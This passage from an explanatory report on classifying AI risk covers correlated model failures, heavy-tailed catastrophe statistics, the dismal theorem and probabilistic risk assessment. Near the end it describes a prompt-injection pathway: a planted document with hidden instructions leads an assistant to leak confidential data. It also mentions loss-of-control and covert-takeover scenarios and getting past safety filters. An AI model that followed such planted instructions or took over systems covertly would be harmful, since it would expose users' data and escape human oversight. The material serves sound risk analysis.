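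Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases in 1984. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the shared faults and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

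Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems and 23 models to make 69 attempts at writing the missile program, across three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 preliminary tests and went on to the million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

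The programs were much more similar than they appeared. Only 21 failed, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. In most of those pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. The most common mistake was in applying a rule about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

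Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program but was much less useful against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

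The experiment covered only one task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems, using 12 models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. A typical program that passed some basic tests was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

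Groups of five from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups did, but they were correct more often (94% of the time, compared with 91%). This is probably because the better models supplied more of the single-model groups. A firm that replaces some copies of a strong model with weaker models may make failures more independent but also more common.

### Shared mistakes and more capable models

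Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to questions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. If a question has three equally plausible wrong answers, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. Real wrong answers are not equally plausible, so a fair comparison has to account for the ones that most models choose.

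Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, made that adjustment for 38 models and ten sets of test questions. To predict which models would make the same mistakes, they also compressed the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together, so the file sizes indicate how similarly two models write.

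After allowing for chance, pairs of models that differed most on this measure shared about half as many mistakes as pairs that differed least. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict. The relationship held on all ten sets of questions but was fairly weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and for similarity of meaning. The measure could help a company shortlist backup models, but the company would still need to test the chosen pair on its own task.

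Ross and colleagues studied whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations and asked how much of a stock to buy or sell. They then removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the stock's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The leftover parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but having the same provider did not significantly predict the correlation. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the leftover variance, because the part the models share does not cancel out.

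They also simulated a market of AI traders and random traders. When the AI traders had accurate information, their correlation was useful, and having more of them kept the price closer to the share's true value. When they all read the same false commentary, which claimed that the share's stated value was 25% to 30% too high, their correlation was harmful, and having more of them increased the pricing error. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

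The evidence for the finding about providers is limited. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they were not independent, and at most three pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out a substantial provider effect. Weak models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with any other model even if they had the same blind spots. Each simulated market used copies of one AI model, so the results do not show how a mixture of models would behave.

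Other results conflict on whether more capable models are more likely to fail together. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues in which more capable models agreed more often on their mistakes. But in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, more capable models had more distinctive failures. The studies used different tasks and measures of correlation, so both results could be right. There is no good basis yet for assuming that more capable models always fail together more often, or that they always do so less often.

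Even if correlation rises with capability, better models could reduce the average harm. Suppose a new model cuts each deployment's yearly chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.1. The 10,000 firms now average one failure a year instead of ten, but the standard deviation of the yearly total is still about 32.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A software failure in 2024 gives some idea of the possible scale. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

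There was no attacker, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The cost was still more than five times the $1 billion threshold in the two state laws. Recovery was slow mainly because staff had to restart or fix many of the computers by hand.

A shared AI fault could be easier to repair than the outage, since a firm can usually switch off a model without disabling the computer it runs on. It could also be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious at once, but a model that approves slightly too many false invoices might go unnoticed for months. The outage therefore shows how much one shared fault can cost, but it doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the cost of a shared AI fault.

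### Variety, central repairs and local safeguards

One response to correlated failure is to use more kinds of model. Suppose the 10,000 firms divide equally among ten models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing at every firm that uses it. A mass failure now happens about once a century instead of once in 1,000 years, but it affects 1,000 firms and costs $100 million rather than $1 billion. The average number of firms affected is still ten a year, and the standard deviation falls from 316 to 100.

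This is a good trade if ten smaller disasters are easier to manage than one large one, as they probably would be for an insurer or a repair service, but a bad one if a single failure is enough to cause the whole harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model with weak safeguards, and has more chances of finding one if there are ten different models to try.

How much variety helps also depends on why the models fail. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine this mathematically for models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. When mistakes come from random choices during training, training several models on the same data with different random choices can make it much less likely that all of them are wrong about the same person. Training more models on the same data will not fix mistakes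 that come from gaps in that data.

For example, suppose a group of creditworthy people makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance to 0.7%. Large language models are far more complicated than the models in this theory, but the distinction is still useful because companies often train them on similar public data.

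A check that does not use AI may be more independent than a second model. An ordinary program that blocks payments to unapproved accounts won't be fooled by a persuasive invoice, because it doesn't read the invoice. Ghanem recommends such fixed rules, along with mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, for the faults they cover. Neither helps if the specification is wrong, and the payment program won't block a payment to a criminal whose account is already approved.

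Central repair is a strong counterargument because firms that share a model also share its fixes. If a fault costs each of the 10,000 firms $1,000 an hour, they lose $1 billion in 100 hours. A developer that corrects the model within two hours limits the loss to $20 million, whereas 10,000 separate systems might take weeks to repair. But central repair does little against a theft that is over in minutes, and the developer cannot force a fix on people who have downloaded the model.

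The CrowdStrike outage also shows that the channel used to deliver fixes can spread a fault. Developers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a few customers first. If an update goes to 1% of the 10,000 firms and any serious fault appears before the next stage, at most 100 firms are affected. But if the update closes a security hole, attackers can keep using it against the other 9,900 firms while they wait.

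Local safeguards do not require anyone to predict the fault. If each firm limits its AI system to $5,000 in payments a day without human approval, 10,000 firms together can lose at most $50 million a day, however correlated their models are. Even an imperfect safeguard helps if it works separately at each firm. One that stops 95% of bad payments would reduce 10,000 simultaneous failures to about 500.

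These figures depend on the safeguards being local. If every firm buys the same payment monitor, or leaves the same faulty default setting in place, the safeguard becomes another shared cause of failure. An assessor therefore has to trace the dependencies of both the safeguards and the models.

Limits of this kind are probably the best of the three responses for payments, because a firm can check that a cap works without knowing why a model might fail. They are much weaker when the harm happens outside the firm. For example, nothing on the firm's own systems can contain a pathogen that someone has made with a model's help.

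## Severity without a usable upper bound

A cap on each firm's automatic payments limits severity, because the firms' combined payments cannot exceed the sum of the caps. No similar sum gives a useful maximum for the loss from a pathogen that spreads from person to person. People often call such a hazard "unbounded", which can mean that the possible loss is infinite, that its limit is too high to help classify the hazard, or that nobody knows the limit.

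### Infinite, too large or unknown

The loss from a cyber incident is limited by what people own and produce, but the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and a limit that high would not help a company choose between risk tiers. Analysts can work out a much lower limit for an attack on one bank by adding up its balances and repair costs, but they don't know the limit for an attack that spreads through shared software. The CrowdStrike outage crashed less than 1% of Windows computers. Crashing fifty times as many might cost fifty times as much, or far more if the firms that do the repairs were also down.

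For an engineered pandemic, the only firm limit on deaths is the world's population of about 8 billion. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports AI researcher Toby Walsh's argument for a lower limit. Viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, because a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, and COVID-19 killed under 1% of humanity. This tendency is weak protection against a designed virus because it depends on how fast the disease kills. Untreated HIV kills most of the people it infects but takes years, which gave it time to spread around the world.

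Loss of control over an AI system has the widest range of outcomes, from a few unwanted emails to the death of everyone. The toll of extinction is larger if it includes people who would otherwise have been born. If humanity would have lasted another million years, with 100 million births a year, that adds 100 trillion people. The total is infinite only if humanity would have lasted forever. The upper limit on less extreme outcomes is unknown because nobody has a list of the systems such an AI could reach.

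Severity becomes infinite because of how an analyst values a loss, for example by treating the end of humanity as infinitely bad, and not because of a count of deaths or dollars. In practice, an unknown limit causes much the same trouble as one that is too high, because an analyst who does not know the real limit has to choose one that is certainly high enough.

### How the assumed limit sets the average

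The choice matters most when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much or all of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If every event kills at least 50 people, the chance that an event kills more than x people is (50/x)^a, where a is the tail exponent. Events with ten times as many deaths are about 32 times rarer if a is 1.5, but only about three times rarer if a is 0.5. On an F-N curve with logarithmic scales, a is the steepness of the line.

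Suppose an event of this kind happens once in 10,000 years, and analysts assume that no event can kill more than a certain number of people.

| Assumed maximum | Average deaths per event, exponent 1.5 | Average deaths per event, exponent 0.5 | Expected deaths per year, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 149 | 7,100 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion | 150 | 224,000 | 22 |
| 8 billion | 150 | 632,000 | 63 |

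With an exponent of 1.5, the maximum hardly matters, and expected deaths are about 0.015 a year in every row. With an exponent of 0.5, the average number of deaths per event is the square root of the product of the minimum and maximum, so it keeps rising with the maximum. If a regulator's top tier covers every hazard above one expected death a year, a hazard with this exponent falls below the threshold when the maximum is 1 million deaths and far above it when the maximum is 8 billion, even though the record of past events could be identical in both cases. The hazard meets HSE's limit for major industrial sites in every row, because events with 50 or more deaths happen half as often as that limit allows.

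With an exponent of 0.5 and a maximum of 8 billion, about 1 event in 140 kills more than a million people, but those events account for 99% of the expected deaths. At an exponent of 1, every tenfold range of event sizes adds the same number of expected deaths, as on HSE's slope −1 line. Each successive range adds fewer if the exponent is above 1 and more if it is below 1, up to the assumed maximum.

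### What a handful of events can show

In principle, we can estimate the exponent from past events. The usual estimate is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(deaths/50) over all of them. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. If ten events give an estimate of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7, which includes both exponents in the table.

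Averaging the death tolls directly is even less reliable. With an exponent of 0.5 and a maximum of 8 billion, there is a 93% chance that none of ten events kills more than a million people, although such events account for nearly all the expected deaths. There is an even chance that the worst of the ten kills fewer than about 11,000, which would put the observed average well below the true average of 632,000.

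More data would help only slowly. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) estimated exponents for national economic disasters, measured by the fall in output or consumption per person. The 30 largest disasters in data on 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 gave an exponent of 2.31, plus or minus 0.43. The 50 largest in a century of data on 24 relatively developed countries gave 3.87, plus or minus 0.55. AI has caused no comparable set of catastrophes from which to make even a rough estimate.

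Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in forecasting AI-caused disasters of several sizes, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger ones. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

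The results of extrapolating from small events to large ones depend heavily on the power law's exponent. If AI caused an event with more than 1,000 deaths once a decade, an exponent of 0.5 would imply an event with more than 800 million deaths about every 9,000 years. An exponent of 1.5 would imply one about every 7 billion years. The extrapolation also assumes that large events arise in the same way as small ones, but a forecaster could learn little about engineered viruses from a thousand deaths caused by faulty medical software.

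### Using the size of the population

Deaths, at least, have an undisputed upper limit, the number of people alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb built a statistical method around this limit and, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), applied it to epidemics of the past 2,500 years. They found that the death tolls had a very heavy tail.

The usual formulas for heavy tails assume that losses have no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb first replace a death toll of y with approximately −H ln(1 − y/H), where H is the population. For a population of 8 billion, a toll of 1 million hardly changes, 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.2 billion becomes about 18 billion, and 8 billion becomes infinite. They fit the tail to the transformed tolls and convert the result back, which gives a finite average however heavy the tail is.

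The average still depends on how an analyst applies the limit. With an exponent of 0.5 and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, leaving out all tolls above the maximum gives the average of 632,000 in the table. Stretching the scale gives about 1.1 million, and counting every toll above the maximum as 8 billion gives nearly 1.3 million. These averages differ by up to a factor of two, while raising the maximum from 1 million to 8 billion increases the average by a factor of 90, so the method removes some of the arbitrariness. It cannot show whether a designed pathogen would follow the same tail as natural diseases, and financial losses have no limit as clear as the population.

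### The dismal theorem

A lack of data can also produce a heavy tail by itself. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved this in what he called the "dismal theorem". Climate change was his main example, but he also listed pandemics and runaway computer systems among the possible catastrophes. His argument has four premises:

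1. People value an extra unit of consumption more as they get poorer, and this value has no limit as consumption approaches zero. With the degree of risk aversion he considers plausible, which is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.
2. The harm depends on a scaling factor that nobody knows exactly, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.
3. Analysts learn about this factor from a limited number of observations, and their starting assumptions do not rule out very large values.
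4. Nothing they know in advance stops consumption from falling almost to zero.

Uncertainty about the scaling factor creates the heavy tail. Suppose losses follow a bell curve, and analysts are 90% sure its standard deviation is 1 but allow a 10% chance that it is 2. The chance of a loss above 5 is 1 in 3.5 million if the standard deviation is 1 and about 1 in 160 if it is 2. The weighted average is about 1 in 1,600, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. Weitzman averages over every possible standard deviation, which gives a tail that declines like that of a Pareto distribution. More observations make this tail thinner, but no finite number removes it.

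As the scaling factor rises, the probability of a disaster of that size falls only as a power of the factor, while the value of extra consumption rises exponentially, so the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. People should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman did not believe that anyone would pay an infinite amount. He therefore set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to how highly society values its own survival. This makes the amount finite, but it grows without limit as that value rises. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that would end all life has a 1 in 200 chance, and society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption. Society should then give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. For the same catastrophe and probability, the formula gives 33%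 if the multiple is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000.

### Which premises hold

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a 2010 paper, he challenged several of these conditions, arguing that society could treat almost zero consumption as extremely bad without treating it as infinitely bad, and that scientists learn from physics and expert judgement as well as from samples of past outcomes. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. A firm limit on the scaling factor rules out the theorem's infinite result.

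He also questioned whether the tail is heavy enough to make the total infinite. If the exponent for falls in consumption is a, halving consumption makes the outcome 2^a times rarer. With a risk aversion of 2, it also makes extra consumption four times as valuable. The total therefore stays finite only if a is above 2. Both estimates from economic disasters are above 2, but the estimate of 2.31 exceeds it by less than its standard error of 0.43.

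Nordhaus concluded that the margin was wider than this because his condition compares risk aversion with the exponent plus one. Adding one is correct for the exponent of the density, which gives the relative likelihood of each level of consumption. But the exponent he estimated describes how often losses exceed each size, and it already includes the added one. His evidence still counts against an infinite result, but less strongly than he suggested. It also comes largely from wars and economic crises in single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world or receive its help.

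Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first version of these objections. He agreed that cutting off the tail or changing the assumption about how people value consumption easily removes the infinity, but argued that the result would still depend on exactly how the analyst did so. The Pareto table supports his argument, since all its averages are finite and the assumed maximum still decides the tier.

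Weitzman accepts that strong prior knowledge about the greatest possible damage solves the problem, and Nordhaus thinks that ice cores provide such knowledge for the climate, so they agree on more than their argument suggests. Developers also have such knowledge for some AI hazards, as when a firm caps its payments. But nobody has found comparable evidence about the greatest possible damage from losing control over a highly capable AI system.

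Another of Nordhaus's objections also applies to AI. The theorem puts a value on avoiding uncertainty but does not compare policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect the choice between policies, however heavy the tail is. A regulator choosing between two kinds of filter may therefore be able to ignore catastrophes that neither filter would stop, although it could not ignore them when deciding whether to allow the model at all.

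### Sudden jumps past a threshold

A heavy tail might also result from the way AI systems fail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system with one varying quantity, which could be its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until the quantity passes a critical level, when it jumps to a different state and the loss is large. The chance of a catastrophic loss is the chance that the quantity passes the critical level by some distance. If developers could identify such a quantity, keeping it well below the critical level would reduce the danger even if they could not estimate the harm.

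A sudden jump does not guarantee a heavy tail. Suppose the quantity follows a bell curve, the critical level is three standard deviations above the average, and each standard deviation beyond that level adds a million deaths. The system then crosses the critical level about 1 time in 740. The chance of more than 1 million deaths is about 1 in 32,000, and of more than 2 million about 1 in 3.5 million. Those probabilities fall too fast for a heavy tail. In this version of the model, losses have a heavy tail only if the quantity itself has one.

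The derivation is also inconsistent, because the main theorem requires the distance past the critical level to shrink towards zero as the loss grows, but a later formula makes it increase with the loss. A shrinking distance would mean that losses are worst just past the critical level and milder further on, which would be a strange way for an AI system to fail. Perrier uses no data from AI systems and leaves open which quantity would pass the critical level. The model therefore illustrates how extreme losses could arise, but gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 0.5 to one of 1.5.

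### Engineering without a known worst case

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues against building superintelligent AI now, think the lack of a known upper bound on severity is itself a reason to stop. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer observe that most projects can do only limited harm. A bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, and the bridge's builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Developers of frontier AI do not know how bad their worst case could be. A list of foreseeable dangers cannot establish an upper bound, because it omits the dangers nobody foresaw.

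Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate their total risk, including an allowance for unknown dangers, and to publish the residual risk they are accepting. They criticize the safety frameworks of five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs, but the objection about unknown dangers still applies. However, this objection establishes only that the limit on severity is unknown. The limit could be low, so the argument also needs some reason to expect very large losses.

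MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, tries to place AI on a risk matrix. Oil and gas companies group risks by factors of ten and, very roughly, accept no single risk greater than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. When an accident could kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people, assessors extend the matrix and look for several layers of protection. Even the extended matrix has no place for AI if, as the engineer assumes, the worst credible outcome is human extinction and its likelihood is 5% to 10%, the median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts.

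The engineer cautions that these figures cover a whole field rather than one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. Expert estimates also vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a December 2024 survey found a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, with a quarter of the answers at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%. On a matrix with factor-of-ten bands, even 1% would be far outside the acceptable region. The risk's place on the matrix therefore depends less on which expert is right than on whether any of these answers measures a real risk. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they do not, because no validated model or method produces them.

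The engineer compares the survey figures with a limit attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton reportedly decided he would leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the best case would still leave a risk of 50 in a million.

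Compton's limit is more than 2 million times higher than HSE's slope −1 line would be at 8 billion deaths. The comparison is loose because his limit is a one-off probability and HSE's line gives a yearly rate. It still shows that severity alone did not determine Compton's limit. He was also weighing the danger that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first.

The physicists did not have to rely on that limit for long. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. They could calculate this because they had one proposed route to disaster and understood the physics of each step. Nobody has equations that connect a model's parameters to the harm it might do, so AI developers cannot yet settle their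 question by calculation.

### The missing pathways

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, argue that people should examine how a disaster could actually happen before accepting a precise-looking estimate. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are less sweeping.

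A 2025 RAND study examined whether AI could cause human extinction. It ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, although they could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. It considered extinction through geoengineering plausible because AI might secretly produce very powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. Critics of the study ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads.

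This is a good objection to treating the two routes differently, but it does not make the worst case smaller. The number of warheads limits the deaths only if AI cannot add to it, so dropping that assumption removes a limit that RAND relied on. The example also shows that tracing a route can narrow a vague question about what AI might do to one that engineers and intelligence agencies can investigate, in this case whether AI could take over factories without anyone noticing.

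The writers in Breakthrough Journal also note that the most publicised incidents of AI systems misbehaving happened during training or testing. They consider misuse by people a more obvious danger and argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war with survivors would still be unthinkable. Their argument is persuasive for setting priorities, because a regulator can act to prevent a million deaths without deciding whether a billion are possible. It is less persuasive as reassurance about future systems, because failing to find a route to catastrophe is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found one if it existed.

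### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

An analyst can make up a small probability of disaster and multiply it by an enormous loss, even if nobody has explained how the disaster could happen. Nordhaus illustrates the consequence with a killer asteroid. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰, or any smaller number above zero.

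Finite losses can cause the same problem. An agency might have to choose between funding a road-safety programme that saves five lives a year and preventing an imagined accident that would kill all 8 billion people. If someone puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 100 million a year, preventing it saves 80 expected lives a year and ranks first. At 1 in 10 billion, it saves 0.8 and the road programme ranks first. No available evidence can distinguish the two probabilities, so the ranking depends on which number someone makes up. A critic could also reverse the first ranking by claiming that the precaution has a 1 in 50 million chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a vaccine.

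Almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction, as Homeland Security Newswire notes. But Weitzman points out that treating every small probability as zero is also arbitrary, because the choice of cut-off then determines which catastrophes count. Not every estimate of extreme harm involves a small probability. A 5% chance of extinction would not be tiny, and the dispute over that figure is about whether it has any basis.

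Nordhaus describes a check that works for both the probability and the assumed maximum. Planners deciding how far buildings should be from an earthquake fault can start with earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then add rarer and rarer ones. If the recommended distance settles at about 100 metres, they can safely stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer. An assessor can likewise raise and lower a guessed probability by a factor of 100, and try several maximum death tolls. If the hazard changes tier each time, its expected harm is not a sound basis for classifying it.

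## Classifying by loss distributions, scenarios and safety cases

When a hazard's severity tier changes with each plausible guess about its worst case, no single tier fits it, but assessors can report more than "unknown". They can describe the full range of possible losses, work through scenarios, or argue that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Each approach still requires someone to judge severity.

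### Loss curves and tail measures

An exceedance curve shows how often analysts expect a loss of at least a given size, as HSE's F-N curves do for deaths. In the earlier example of 10,000 copies of one AI system that average ten failures a year, the curve for independent failures is very different from the curve for one shared fault that makes every copy fail.

| Failures in a year | Chance if independent | Chance if one shared fault fails all |
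|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 20 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 30 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 10,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The curves cross at about 21 failures, so which case is worse depends on how many failures an organization can handle. If a repair service can handle 15 a year, independent failures would overwhelm it about once in 20 years and a shared fault once in 1,000 years. A government that can cope with 100 failures has almost nothing to fear from independent ones and should worry only about the shared fault.

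People who want a single number often use value at risk, a threshold that the year's loss has at most a small, stated chance of exceeding. For the 99% value at risk, that chance is 1%. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

For independent copies, the 99% value at risk is 18 failures and the expected shortfall is about 19. For the shared fault, the value at risk is 0, because the fault occurs in fewer than 1% of years. Its expected shortfall is 1,000, because a tenth of the worst 1% of years have 10,000 failures and the rest have none. A regulator who relied on value at risk would therefore treat the shared fault as harmless, even though its expected shortfall is about 50 times that of independent failures. At the 99.95% level, the value at risk is 22 for independent copies and 10,000 for the shared fault, so the choice of level can reverse the ranking.

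Value at risk also lets a company hide a risk by splitting it into parts and assessing each separately. Suppose two independent faults each have a 0.9% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 1.8% chance of causing at least one such loss, so their combined value at risk is $1 billion. Expected shortfall prevents this because the combined figure can never exceed the sum of the separate ones. In this example, it is $900 million for each fault and about $1.01 billion for the two combined.

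Expected shortfall is therefore the better measure for correlated failures, but it still depends on the assumed maximum loss. For example, the heavy-tailed hazard that kills at least 50 people once in 10,000 years, with a tail exponent of 0.5, has a 99% value at risk of zero deaths whatever the maximum. Its expected shortfall is about 70 deaths if the maximum is 1 million and about 6,300 if it is 8 billion. Showing this uncertainty would take a set of curves, one for each plausible maximum.

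Past losses are unlikely to show which curve is right, because 20 years of records have an 82% chance of including none of the worst 1% of years. Analysts therefore have to estimate the far end of the curve by considering how a disaster could happen.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it. Nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of faults that could damage a reactor core. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they chose to cover many dangers roughly rather than a few precisely.

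The assessor starts from a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. The assessor then supposes that one item at a time reaches the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The harm may come from incompetence, such as bad advice to a power station, or from competence, such as an effective plan for fraud.

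The next step is to trace the pathway from the system to the harm. In one example, an AI assistant answers questions using a store of documents and can add outside documents to it. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the store, retrieves it later while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. An assessor can find this pathway by working forwards from the assistant's ability to add documents or backwards from the leak.

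Assessors also consider how harm spreads, using a list of mechanisms that Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators. For example, a diagnostic model may make slightly biased decisions about one group of patients. Small harms accumulate as more doctors use it, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and medical practice adapts to rely on the results. Someone who tested the model in one clinic would see only the first of these steps.

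The assessor estimates how likely a pathway is by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. If there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 2% chance that someone misuses that ability if it exists, and a 1% chance that such misuse leads to harm, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Test results can support the estimates for individual steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to evade the filter.

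Because exact figures are rarely credible, the workbook uses bands. Likelihood bands mostly span a factor of ten. The severity bands are wider:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad crash involving several cars |
| 2, tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
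| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

A table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The result is still a risk matrix, but a better one than the government agency used for its four events. It gives the factory fire a 3 and the pandemic a 6, whereas the agency's matrix tied them. It gives both the ferry sinking and the warehouse explosion a 3, which is a smaller error than ranking the ferry higher. The top severity band runs only from 500 million deaths to the whole population, a factor of about 16, so severity varies much less within it than within a category that starts at one death.

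Some risks are still rated above others with far more expected deaths. A 1 in 1,100 chance of 3 million deaths gets a 5, while a 1 in 90 million chance of 600 million deaths gets a 6, although the first has about 400 times the expected deaths. Someone especially averse to global disasters might defend that ranking, but a gap in the likelihood table is harder to defend. The table has no band for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, and at the highest severity the risk level drops from 6 to 0 across that gap. An assessor who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion therefore can't tell whether to give it a fairly high rating or the lowest one.

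The money column also needs checking. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 equate each death with $10 million of damage, but level 4 equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, which is probably a misprint for $400 billion. As printed, the table puts a $100 billion loss with no deaths in level 4 instead of level 3.

Multiplying bands also multiplies their uncertainty. If each of three steps has a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole pathway has a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. At severity level 3, that range covers risk levels from 2 to 4. The workbook therefore requires assessors to record their assumptions, evidence quality, known uncertainties and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. This is a large improvement on Khlaaf's skin-cancer example, which had a code but no calculation. A critic who disagrees with a rating can find the step responsible and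 supply a different number.

For each group of items, the workbook's summary reports the highest risk level of any scenario, so that mild results cannot dilute a severe one. But this maximum does not reflect the number of scenarios. Suppose there are 100 separate ways in which a system could kill 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance per year. Each scenario is rated 4, so the summary also shows a 4. The scenarios' combined chance is about 2% a year, which would be rated 6. A second output counts the scenarios in every cell, so a careful reader would notice the 100 entries.

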